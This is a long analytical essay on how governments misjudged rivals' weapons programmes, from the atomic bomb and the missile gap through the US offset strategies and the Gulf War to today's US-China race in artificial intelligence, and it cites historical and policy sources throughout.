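The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb had good reasons to fear that Germany was ahead. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and Germany still had first-rate physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. It also controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and, from 1940, a plant in Norway that made heavy water, a material useful in some reactors. These facts suggested that Germany could try to build a bomb, but the Allies knew little about what it was actually doing.

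In June 1942 Germany decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists working on it thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Some research continued, but the scientists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Also in June 1942, President Roosevelt approved plans to build the factories for an American bomb. The project eventually cost about $2 billion.

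The United States also sent a mission called Alsos to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out how far Germany had got toward an atomic bomb. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that a German physicist had left behind in Strasbourg. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. General Groves wanted more proof, and Alsos kept searching until it had captured the main German laboratories and scientists in the spring of 1945.

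By late 1944 the Manhattan Project no longer depended on the fear of a German bomb that had started it. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September that they might use the bomb against Japan. The factories were nearly complete, and officials would have found it hard to explain to Congress why they had spent so much and stopped just short of a weapon. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of the year because Germany had no bomb, but almost all of his colleagues stayed.

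### Threats that governments missed

While Britain exaggerated what German bombers could do, both it and the United States underrated Japanese aircraft. The Mitsubishi Zero, a naval fighter, first fought over China in 1940 and easily defeated the fighters it met. Claire Chennault, an American adviser to the Chinese air force, sent warnings to Washington, but few officers believed Japan could have built such an aircraft. Britain equipped its squadrons in Malaya with the Brewster Buffalo, a slower and less agile fighter, which the British commander in the region thought was good enough.

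In December 1941 Zeros escorted bombers some 500 miles from Formosa to the Philippines, so far for a fighter that some Americans assumed they had come from carriers. A better estimate of the Zero would have given Allied pilots a chance to prepare, though it might not have saved Malaya, since Britain badly needed its modern fighters elsewhere. The Americans studied the Zero's weaknesses properly only after they recovered a nearly intact one from an Aleutian island in July 1942. Its designers had saved weight by leaving out armour and self-sealing fuel tanks, and it was hard to roll at high speed.

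American forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb got worse as analysts had more time to study the programme. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that in October 1946 they expected the bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

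American analysts based their estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb mainly on its uranium supply. The Soviet Union had little high-grade ore, and the analysts calculated its supply from prewar geological surveys. They assumed that Soviet scientists would need about as long as the Manhattan Project had taken to get from a small reactor to a bomb. But the Soviet Union was mining poorer ore in the Urals, and it had help from spies and German specialists. Its scientists also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known in 1942.

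Good evidence about the Soviet nuclear programme reached Washington. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping thirty tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for that much was extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for as much as sixty tons of uranium a month. Analysts accepted that this pointed to two large reactors, but they trusted their figures for Soviet ore more and concluded that the programme could not be going well.

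Truman kept the defence budget below $15 billion a year while his analysts expected the American atomic monopoly to last. A correct forecast might have led him to spend more, or to try harder for an agreement on atomic weapons before the monopoly ended. As a precaution, officials such as Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission pressed for a system to detect foreign tests, and an interim version was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, according to the National Security Archive. Without it, the United States might not have learned for some time that its forecast was wrong.

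### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the 1950s American analysts overestimated Soviet bomber strength. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 of the new Soviet Bison heavy bombers. The Soviet air force seems to have flown about 18, ten of them twice. Analysts also estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could build at full capacity, and some forecasts reached 800 by about 1960. In 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force roughly $900 million more than Eisenhower had asked for.

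In July 1956 the U-2 spy plane began photographing Soviet airfields and found far fewer bombers than expected. The Soviet Union ended the decade with fewer than 200 heavy bombers, while the United States built 744 B-52s. Soviet leaders had chosen to spend on missiles instead.

American analysts had estimated in March 1957 that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite that year, and Soviet scientists had announced that they would, although Sputnik is often remembered as another failure to see a threat coming. Officials underestimated the public alarm and how heavy a satellite the Soviet R-7 rocket could lift. The rocket's public success gave analysts good reason to expect that the Soviet Union would build many more.

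In December 1957, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet missile programme might be on a "crash" basis. The following year, they thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 ICBMs within a few years. *National Intelligence Estimate* (1960), which the State Department later published, considered several possible rates of production. At the fastest rate, the Soviet Union could severely damage most American bomber bases in a single salvo by about mid-1961. The dispute over numbers mattered because a lead of that size might have allowed a disarming first strike.

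As mid-1961 approached, the estimates for that date shrank.

| When analysts made the estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| **Early 1960** | 140–200 |
| **June 1961** | 50–100 |
| **September 1961** | 10–25 |

A CIA study (1975) attributes the dispute to a major "information gap", which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed in late 1961. By then, satellites had covered more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), from that September, explains that the Soviet Union had probably chosen to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first missiles while it developed a better one. The threat to Europe was much larger, and analysts had judged it well. They counted about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within range of NATO targets.

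Even the September estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet ICBM launchers was too high. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear planner who later turned against the arms race, recalled that the estimate gave the Soviet Union four ICBMs, all at Plesetsk. The document does not contain that figure, and its analysts had not confirmed that Plesetsk had launchers. But historians now know that there were four launchers at Plesetsk and one or two more at the test range, so Ellsberg's number was close. By his account, the United States had about forty ICBMs at the time.

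John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election. His administration knew within its first year that the gap was in America's favour, but it still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. The Soviet force then grew. An American estimate published by the State Department put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, and around 1970 it overtook the American force. American analysts had first overestimated the Soviet force, but their forecasts in the mid-1960s were too low.

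### Why estimates go wrong

Secrecy causes errors, but whether analysts overestimate or underestimate a rival depends on how they fill in the parts they cannot see. The Soviet Union hid its progress towards a bomb in the 1940s and its shortage of missiles in 1960 equally well, but the two secrets led to opposite errors.

One way to overestimate a threat is to assume the worst. People who plan hospitals for a war have a duty to do this, but other officials may then mistake the worst case for a forecast. The Ministry of Health had no means of disputing the Air Staff's figures, and by 1937 most senior civil servants did not know where the multiplier of fifty had come from. Cautious assumptions also compound, so planners who double the likely number of bombers, the load of each bomber and the casualties per ton will predict eight times the likely number of casualties.

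Estimates can also go wrong through mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and works as one's own side does. British airmen who believed in bombing cities expected Germany to give priority to it. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to follow the Manhattan Project's timetable, and later to build its first ICBM in large numbers. Mirror-imaging can make estimates too high or too low, while contempt for a rival, as with the Zero, makes them too low.

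Institutional interests also affected the estimates. The US Air Force, which stood to get most of the new missiles, dissented from the September 1961 estimate and put the Soviet force at about fifty launchers. It argued partly that aggressive Soviet foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force, so it was treating Khrushchev's bluff as evidence. The Army and the Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave lower estimates. Aircraft and missile companies also gained from the contracts, and Eisenhower warned in his farewell address of January 1961 about the influence of a "military-industrial complex". Self-interest does not explain every estimate, however. In 1935 the RAF stood to gain from exaggerating German strength, but its figure was lower and more accurate than the one politicians believed.

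Rivals often want others to overestimate them. Hermann Göring, who ran the German air force, wanted large numbers of aircraft to impress Hitler and to let Hitler impress the world, so he put too little of Germany's production into spare parts. Analysts also have careers to consider. The CIA's estimating office closed in 1950, and its critics pointed above all to its failure to predict the Soviet bomb. Its successors had reason to think it was safer to warn too early than too late.

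### When a mistaken fear is still reasonable

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that American experts twice rushed to build a weapon because they wrongly thought they were in a race, first against Germany for the atomic bomb and then against the Soviet Union for ICBMs. Both efforts brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner, and some of the people involved came to regret their part. Belfield and Ruhl want governments to collect more intelligence and judge it calmly before they start to race, though they do not say that every fear of a race is false.

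States may be especially prone to overestimating their rivals in artificial intelligence, because outsiders can verify software less easily than missiles. Missy Cummings, an AI expert, points out that a state can fake advances in AI fairly easily. Rivals might then spend heavily to match something that does not exist. People now disagree in a similar way about whether China is racing to build AGI.

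The case against building ICBMs is weaker than the case against building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM before the United States did and was already working on a better one, so American restraint would probably have delayed these missiles by a few years at most. Even on the bomb, Belfield and Ruhl concede that American scientists were "surely right" to push for a sprint in 1942, given how little anyone knew about the German programme.

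That concession rests on the general argument that a mistaken fear can still be worth acting on if being late would be disastrous. Suppose that racing costs 1 unit and that facing an armed rival unprepared would mean a loss of 50. If racing would prevent that loss, it is worth the money whenever the chance that the rival is building the weapon is above 2 percent. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American output in 1944, and it was meant to prevent a Nazi monopoly on atomic bombs. Even a small chance of such a monopoly justified the project.

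Racing can also create dangers, by provoking a rival or producing a weapon that spreads. If those dangers would add another 10 units of harm, racing is worthwhile only when the chance is above 22 percent. Leaving these dangers out makes almost any race look prudent, because someone can always imagine a loss large enough to justify it.

The chance that a fear is correct changes as evidence comes in, so a decision that was reasonable at the start may need a new justification later. In June 1942, the United States could not have known that Germany was giving up on an atomic bomb. By the end of 1944 it had strong evidence of this, so the argument for finishing its own bomb had to rest on Japan or the Soviet Union. Similarly, the fear of hundreds of Soviet missiles in 1958 gave the United States good reason to disperse its bombers and develop missiles of its own. But it needed some other reason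 to build a thousand missiles after September 1961, when US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had far fewer than feared.

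## What did the American lead in precision weapons achieve, and how did it lead to AI?

The missile gap was imaginary, but the Soviet Union did have a larger army than the Western allies. Twice during the Cold War the United States tried to make up for this with better technology, which the Pentagon calls an offset strategy. The first relied on nuclear weapons. The second produced the guided weapons that helped defeat Iraq in 1991. A third, launched in 2014 to counter China and Russia, turned to artificial intelligence.

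### Two answers to inaccurate bombs

In 1944, half of the bombs that the American Eighth Air Force dropped landed more than about 3,500 feet from their targets. *Mitchell Institute 25 Year Desert Storm Anniversary*, a speech by Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, describes two ways to overcome this inaccuracy. An atomic bomb destroys such a wide area that a miss hardly matters, while a guided weapon corrects its course on the way to the target.

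The United States first used atomic weapons to offset the Soviet advantage in troops. Work's *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* recounts that President Eisenhower thought NATO would need 92 divisions to have any chance of stopping 175 Soviet ones. (Pentagon analysts worked out in the 1960s that many of the 175 were badly under strength.) The allies could not afford 92 divisions, so Eisenhower cut troop numbers and threatened to use nuclear weapons instead. Under a 1953 policy paper, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions" in a war. *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (1953) reports that the State and Defense departments could not agree on what that meant.

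The threat became less believable as the Soviet Union built up its own nuclear forces, because carrying it out would invite nuclear attacks on American cities. By the 1970s the United States wanted a way to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe without starting a nuclear war.

### Guided bombs, stealth and Assault Breaker

Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, and William Perry, his head of weapons development, led the second offset from 1977. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Perry on Precision Strike* (1997), Perry recalls that the Soviet Union and its allies had about three times as many tanks, guns and armoured carriers as NATO. His plan combined weapons that rarely missed, aircraft that radar could barely see, and sensors to find targets for them.

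Precision weapons already existed, and American forces used about 10,000 guided munitions over Vietnam in 1972. To use a laser-guided bomb, an airman shines a laser at the target, and a sensor in the bomb's nose steers it towards the reflected light. Texas Instruments, one of the companies that invented the microchip, made the first guidance kits.

Getting the aircraft to the target was harder. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003) describes a 1972 raid on a bridge in North Vietnam in which 16 aircraft carried the bombs and another 27 jammed, confused or attacked the air defences. In the 1973 Middle East war, Israel lost more than 100 combat aircraft in 18 days to the same type of Soviet air defences.

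The theory that made stealth aircraft practical came from the Soviet Union. In 1975 Denys Overholser, an engineer at the aircraft company Lockheed, found a 1966 paper by the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev that showed how to calculate the radar reflections from certain shapes. Lockheed turned the equations into software in under six weeks and used it to design an aircraft made of flat panels that reflect radar away from its source. The US Air Force saw little use for a slow, clumsy aircraft that could only fly at night, but it agreed to help pay for the prototypes on condition that the money for production would not come from programmes it cared about more. Perry then pushed the design into production as the F-117.

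The most ambitious project was Assault Breaker, run by DARPA, as ARPA was now called. Soviet forces planned to attack in waves, and NATO would have run out of short-range missiles while tanks were still coming. Under Assault Breaker, an airborne radar would spot the later waves far behind the front, and a ground station would work out where they were going. Missiles would then fly there and release small homing weapons over the tanks. In a test in New Mexico in December 1982, five of these weapons hit five stationary tanks. The project cost a little over $200 million.

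The US armed services never fielded the complete system. The Air Force preferred to attack from crewed aircraft and the Army from the ground and from helicopters, so they developed the radar and the missile separately. Even so, in 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, said that such "reconnaissance-strike complexes" could be as destructive as small nuclear weapons. His alarm is good evidence that the programme worried Soviet planners, but they were worrying about a better system than the United States actually had. Work credits the second offset with helping to end the Cold War, because the Soviet Union could not afford to match it, but he was promoting a successor to it at the time, and the Soviet Union had many other problems.

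### The Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 with an army that mostly used Soviet-designed equipment. From 17 January 1991 an American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for 43 days, and in the last 100 hours its ground troops drove them out of Kuwait. Of the coalition's 795,000 troops, 240 were killed in the fighting, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its quick victory of 1967 was more than ten times higher. According to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996), every published forecast of the coalition's losses was at least three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

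The American lead in precision weapons is the best case on record for overmatch, and many people concluded that these weapons had transformed war. According to Bloomgarden and Conetta, hitting a 6,000-square-foot target with 2,000-pound bombs took 9,000 bombs and 1,500 flights in the Second World War. In the Gulf War it took 30 unguided bombs and eight flights, or one laser-guided bomb.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, checked such claims against records of the air campaign. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that the coalition had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed. A target could be a whole air base, so even an accurate bomb would often not have been enough. Commanders also bombed some targets again because they did not know whether the first attack had worked. The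 F-117 hit its targets with 41 to 60 percent of its bombs, while the Pentagon had reported 80 percent. Clouds, smoke and humidity blocked many sensors, and pilots sometimes could not tell a tank from a truck.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), an earlier summary of the same work, reported that guided munitions made up 8 percent of the tonnage and 84 percent of the cost, so a ton of them cost about sixty times as much as a ton of unguided ones. Perry replied that the right measure was targets destroyed, and that accurate weapons also spared civilians and exposed fewer aircrews to danger. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked the summary more harshly. Perry had run the programme and the magazine belongs to an air force lobby group, but they had a point about the aircrews, because destroying a target in fewer flights puts fewer crews at risk. GAO called the war perhaps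 the most successful that the United States fought in the twentieth century. Its evidence shows that the technology was less reliable than advertised, but not that it was unimportant.

### Biddle's argument about skill

Stephen Biddle, an American defence analyst, asked why the coalition lost so few soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. Bombing could not fully explain it, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived and many of their crews fought. Better tanks could not fully explain it either, because US Marines in 1960s tanks suffered no heavier losses than soldiers in the latest M1A1s. In exercises at the Army's training centre in California, a skilled resident unit simulating Soviet tanks almost always beat visiting units with M1A1s.

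Biddle argued that the new technology let skilled troops punish mistakes far more severely than before, and that the Iraqis made many. His main example was the Battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991, in which an American cavalry regiment attacked a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Iraqis had put their tanks behind piles of loose sand, which stood out on the flat desert and could not stop a shell. Their forward observers failed to warn them of the attack. Many crews had left their vehicles because aircraft kept bombing the vehicles, and some apparently mistook the American attack for another air raid and ran for shelter. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost two, one to Iraqi fire and one to fire from their own side.

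Researchers had recorded this battle in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. They changed one or more conditions at a time and counted how many of the American vehicles were lost, out of fewer than 70.

| Simulated conditions | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| **As in the real battle** | 2 |
| **Iraqis dug in properly but had no warning** | 5 |
| **Iraqis had warning but were poorly dug in** | About 2 |
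| **Iraqis dug in properly and had warning** | Almost 50 |
| **Both Iraqi errors, but no American thermal sights** | 16 |
| **Both Iraqi errors, but no American thermal sights or control of the air** | 40 |
| **Both Iraqi errors, but the Americans arrived strung out** | More than 25 |

Correcting either Iraqi error alone made almost no difference, but correcting both raised American losses from 2 to almost 50. The technology was powerful enough for American forces to exploit a single mistake, but it helped them much less against an enemy who made none.

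Biddle (1997) explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that the simulated Iraqis fought as well as Americans in every respect except the two errors. The figure of almost 50 therefore describes a battle against American-quality troops with Iraqi equipment, and the real Iraqi army could not have achieved that result just by digging better fighting positions.

The political scientist Daryl Press objected that either skill or technology alone would have been enough. At the Burqan oilfield, he noted, Marines without the best equipment repelled an Iraqi attack. At Wadi al Batin, the Americans crushed Iraqi tanks even at close range, where their long-range sights gave them no advantage. Biddle answered that defending, as the Marines did, is easier than attacking, and that the Iraqis at Wadi al Batin were hardly skilled, since at least 76 of their tanks scored between four and eleven hits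 in all. Other critics gave more credit to air power, or to the coalition's better knowledge of where the forces on both sides were.

Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. The coalition would very probably have beaten Iraq with older weapons or less skilful troops, as Press argued. Biddle better explains why it won with so few deaths. His argument also implies that a technological lead helps less against a competent opponent, and the United States has not fought a large, competent army since that war.

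### Afghanistan and Iraq

Victory in the Gulf War freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. RealClearHistory's *Gulf War 'Success' Bred American Hubris* (2022) criticizes the haphazard way the war ended. At the ceasefire talks the American commander let Iraq keep flying helicopters, and Saddam used them to crush uprisings. American aircraft then patrolled Iraqi skies for twelve years. According to Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*, the air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo in those years strengthened American faith in air power, even though local ground forces had been fighting in both places.

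At first the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 seemed to justify this faith. In Afghanistan, small teams of American special forces called in air strikes for local allies and brought down the Taliban government in about two months. In 2003 American and British troops reached Baghdad in three weeks. But by the time the United States left Iraq in 2011, almost 4,500 of its troops had died there, most of them after the Iraqi army collapsed. In Afghanistan, the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

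The second offset, designed with tanks in mind, gave American forces weapons that could destroy whatever their sensors could find. The insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had few tanks. They lived among civilians and planted bombs by the roadside, and the Taliban could retreat to Pakistan. A guided bomb could hit any house in Afghanistan, but American forces first had to know who was inside, and killing the wrong people made new enemies. Precision weapons were well suited to expelling an army from Kuwait, but the United States was now trying to build governments that Iraqis and Afghans would accept and defend, which it could not do by destroying targets alone.

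The United States kept its dominance in conventional warfare despite its struggles in Afghanistan and Iraq, as an essay in War on the Rocks observes. Decisive military superiority, however, means that a rival cannot win. The United States outmatched the Taliban in nearly every battle it fought in Afghanistan, but the Taliban still won the war. In Iraq, it had superiority over the Iraqi army but not over the insurgents who came afterward.

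### China studies the war

Chinese officers watched the 1991 Gulf War closely, partly because Iraq had many Chinese-made tanks. In 1993 China's leaders told the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to prepare for local wars "under high-technology conditions". In 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and China could do little about them. China cut hundreds of thousands of soldiers, bought Russian ships, submarines and fighters, and put more money into missiles. In 2016 it replaced its seven army-dominated military regions with five commands that control land, sea and air forces together.

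The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that PLA writers concluded that the services had to fight jointly and adopted the American idea of a revolution in military affairs, but paid too little attention to the skill that Biddle emphasized. This could be a serious weakness, since China has not fought a major war since 1979.

China needed to keep American forces away from its own coast, not match them worldwide, so it developed what the Pentagon calls anti-access and area-denial weapons. The best known is the DF-21D, a ballistic missile that can steer towards a ship. It has a range of about 1,500 kilometres and entered service around 2010. The newest American carrier cost about $13 billion, which would probably buy hundreds of these missiles. By Jervis's dollar test, that difference in price favours the side trying to keep ships out. China also needed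 satellites and radars to find a moving ship, so it built its own version of the network that had alarmed Ogarkov. Taiwan has reason to see these weapons differently, because missiles that keep the US Navy away would also protect an invasion fleet.

### A long lead with mixed results

The United States was clearly first with a working network of precision weapons. Work said the advantage had lasted nearly four decades, counting from the 1970s. Measured from the 1991 war to the DF-21D, it lasted about twenty years in the waters near China and longer elsewhere. The lead in stealth aircraft lasted more than thirty years. By either measure, the precision advantage far outlasted the atomic monopoly, even though the theory of stealth was in print and the weapons had been shown on television. A rival could learn how a guided bomb worked long before it had the satellites, training and money to use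 thousands of them.

The American lead in precision weapons decided the wars against Iraq's army in 1991 and 2003. It was less useful for forcing concessions by threat. Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait when threatened in 1991, and he refused to leave Iraq in 2003 even though he had already seen what the weapons could do.

It is hard to say whether the lead made Americans safer. For twenty years no state could challenge them in a conventional war, and far fewer of them died in the Gulf War than would have with older weapons. But the ease of that victory probably led them to underestimate the casualties and expense of invading Iraq in 2003. The lead also gave China a reason to arm, although with its economy growing so fast, China would surely have modernized its forces anyway. The technology also spread to weaker states. In September 2019 an attack with drones and cruise missiles, which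 the United States blamed on Iran, temporarily shut down about half of Saudi Arabia's oil production.

### The Third Offset and AlphaGo

By 2014 American officials thought their advantage was shrinking. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the third offset that November. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, he was the first senior official to say publicly that other states were challenging America's way of sending forces overseas. Work, who led the effort, said rivals had studied American methods during thirteen years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan and had stolen designs through computer networks.

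Work did not promise another forty-year lead. In the 1950s and 1970s, he said, the United States had one main rival and could pick a technology that the rival would struggle to copy. Now it had several rivals, and businesses were developing the most important technologies, which anyone could buy. He expected to update the strategy indefinitely, much like the qualitative arms race that Huntington described. By the end of 2015 his priorities included machines capable of "deep learning", according to MITRE's *Third Offset Strategy*. Deep learning, in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data, had produced most of the recent progress in AI. Work hoped AI would speed up the networks that connected sensors to weapons.

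In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to check them all. AlphaGo learned from human games and then from playing against itself, and some of its best moves surprised experts. Many people in East Asia regard Go as a model of strategy, and tens of millions of Chinese viewers watched the match. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player ranked first in the world.

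Chinese military writers discussed the matches as a sign that machines might soon outthink commanders. Go is a poor model of war, because it has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. But the comparison appealed to an army whose officers had no recent experience of war and might hope that AI could make up for that lack. In October 2017 President Xi Jinping called for faster "intelligentisation" of the military, a term that covers the use of AI to recognize targets, advise commanders and direct groups of drones. China's defence white paper of 2019 said that war was moving in this direction.

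The Chinese government had published a national AI plan in July 2017. The plan aimed for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion). The government had already been promoting AI as an industry before AlphaGo made the plan more urgent. Most of the plan concerned the economy, health care and public services, but American officials took particular notice of its call for civilian and military researchers to share their work.

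### From Project Maven to chip controls

Work set up Project Maven in April 2017. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven used AI to pick out vehicles, buildings and people. GAO had found that pilots in the Gulf War sometimes could not recognize what their sensors showed them, and Maven addressed that problem. By the end of the year, American forces were using Maven against the Islamic State group. Google supplied some of the software, but after thousands of its employees protested, it decided in June 2018 not to renew the contract. Unlike Perry's contractors, who had worked for the Pentagon as a matter of course, the best AI engineers had other customers.

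Congress created a National Security Commission on AI in 2018, with Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, as chairman and Work as his deputy. Its final report, in March 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It urged the government to raise spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, and to stay at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips.

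On 7 October 2022 the US government began requiring companies to get a licence before selling China the most advanced AI chips or the machines for making them. The limits were based on how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. The controls also covered many chips that foreign factories made with American technology, and they limited the help Americans could give China's most advanced chip plants. The government said China was using advanced AI chips to design weapons and speed up military decisions. The same chips train models for hospitals and shops, so the controls slowed civilian work too.

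In its earlier offsets, the United States had mainly tried to advance faster than the Soviet Union, although it had also restricted exports there. The chip controls put much more emphasis on slowing China down. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had explained the reasoning three weeks earlier, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies. A country can stop once it has a two-generation lead, but the goal of the largest possible lead has no such stopping point. It also conflicted with China's plan to be first by 2030, since both governments could not succeed.

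## Who is racing in AI now, and how far is the race military?

OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the October 2022 chip controls, and presidents as well as engineers were soon discussing AI. American politicians of both parties now talk about a race with China, but they disagree about what winning means. Some want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable people. Others want the world to use American chips and software. The Pentagon wants to give its forces new AI faster than any enemy can. China's government talks mostly about spreading AI through its economy.

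Only the United States and China are serious contenders in AI. In 2024, American developers produced 40 notable AI models, Chinese developers 15 and European developers three, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 percent.

### What Washington wants

Many of President Biden's officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how these ideas spread, and cites Axios reporters who were told privately that Biden's senior staff had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a national security memorandum that compared AI with radar, satellite navigation and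 nuclear propulsion, which Americans had developed to gain "a decisive edge".

The following month, a commission that advises Congress on China went further and recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The original Manhattan Project was a secret government effort, whereas President Trump has left private companies to build advanced AI and tried to remove obstacles for them.

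Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, released that July, declared the country "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and called for fewer regulations (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). Klare describes this as a hands-off policy. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) instead describes a government asserting its influence over the whole industry, from chips to applications, and moving closer to the Chinese model. Both descriptions fit, because Trump wanted fewer rules on what companies could build but also wanted more say in where they sold it.

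David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, defined winning the AI race as the world running on American technology rather than China's. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. On that view, there is less reason to keep chips from China, and selling them can even count as winning by Sacks's definition. The administration has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China on certain conditions. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. But a government that wanted the largest possible lead would hardly sell its rival the means to catch up, and Rendall and colleagues take the sales as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently.

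### The Pentagon's seven projects

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered it to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins", and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. He also started seven projects and gave each six months to show something to its users.

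| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| **Swarm Forge** | Test new ways of fighting with and against AI, by pairing elite units with technologists |
| **Agent Network** | Develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| **Ender's Foundry** | Improve combat simulations, to stay ahead of enemies that use AI |
| **Open Arsenal** | Turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours |
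| **Project Grant** | Make deterrence less static, through "dynamic pressure" |
| **GenAI.mil** | Give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff |
| **Enterprise Agents** | Use AI agents to change how the department does its office work |

The first five concern fighting or intelligence. The last two would suit any large company.

Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He told managers to buy systems with parts they could replace at commercial speed, "to maintain overmatch". This is an unusual way to seek overmatch, because in 1991 the United States had stealth aircraft that no other country could buy, while under the 30-day rule its forces may get a model a month after ordinary customers do.

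Any advantage must therefore come mostly from what the military adds. Hegseth pointed to two decades of data from combat and intelligence operations, which he thought no other military could replicate. He also wanted units to experiment constantly and share their findings within days. In Biddle's account of the Gulf War, skilled troops got far more out of new technology than unskilled troops would have. Hegseth's plan has more in common with that account than with the race for the atomic bomb.

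### A decisive and enduring advantage

Trump made the ambition national policy on 5 June 2026, promising in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". Like Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible", this goal has no stopping point. Any rival that wants to be secure against American power has to prevent the advantage from being decisive.

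Trump's memorandum, which replaced Biden's, told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to buy advanced models from several suppliers, and to make sure that no company or enemy could switch off or secretly alter an AI system they relied on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its main directive on autonomous weapons. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says this update could radically change how the United States uses AI in war.

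In one provision, Trump told the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. Poor information about rivals was a weakness in earlier races. For years, Americans armed against Soviet bomber and missile forces that they greatly overestimated, until U-2 planes and CORONA satellites collected better information.

Observers disagreed about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from prioritizing caution to prioritizing speed. Klare saw a more cautious government, because Trump also required rigorous testing and, three days earlier, had set up a voluntary system for companies to submit powerful models for review before release. Most of the memorandum's safeguards, however, are meant to make AI dependable for its users. They would slow a careless supplier, but they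 do not show that the government wants a smaller lead.

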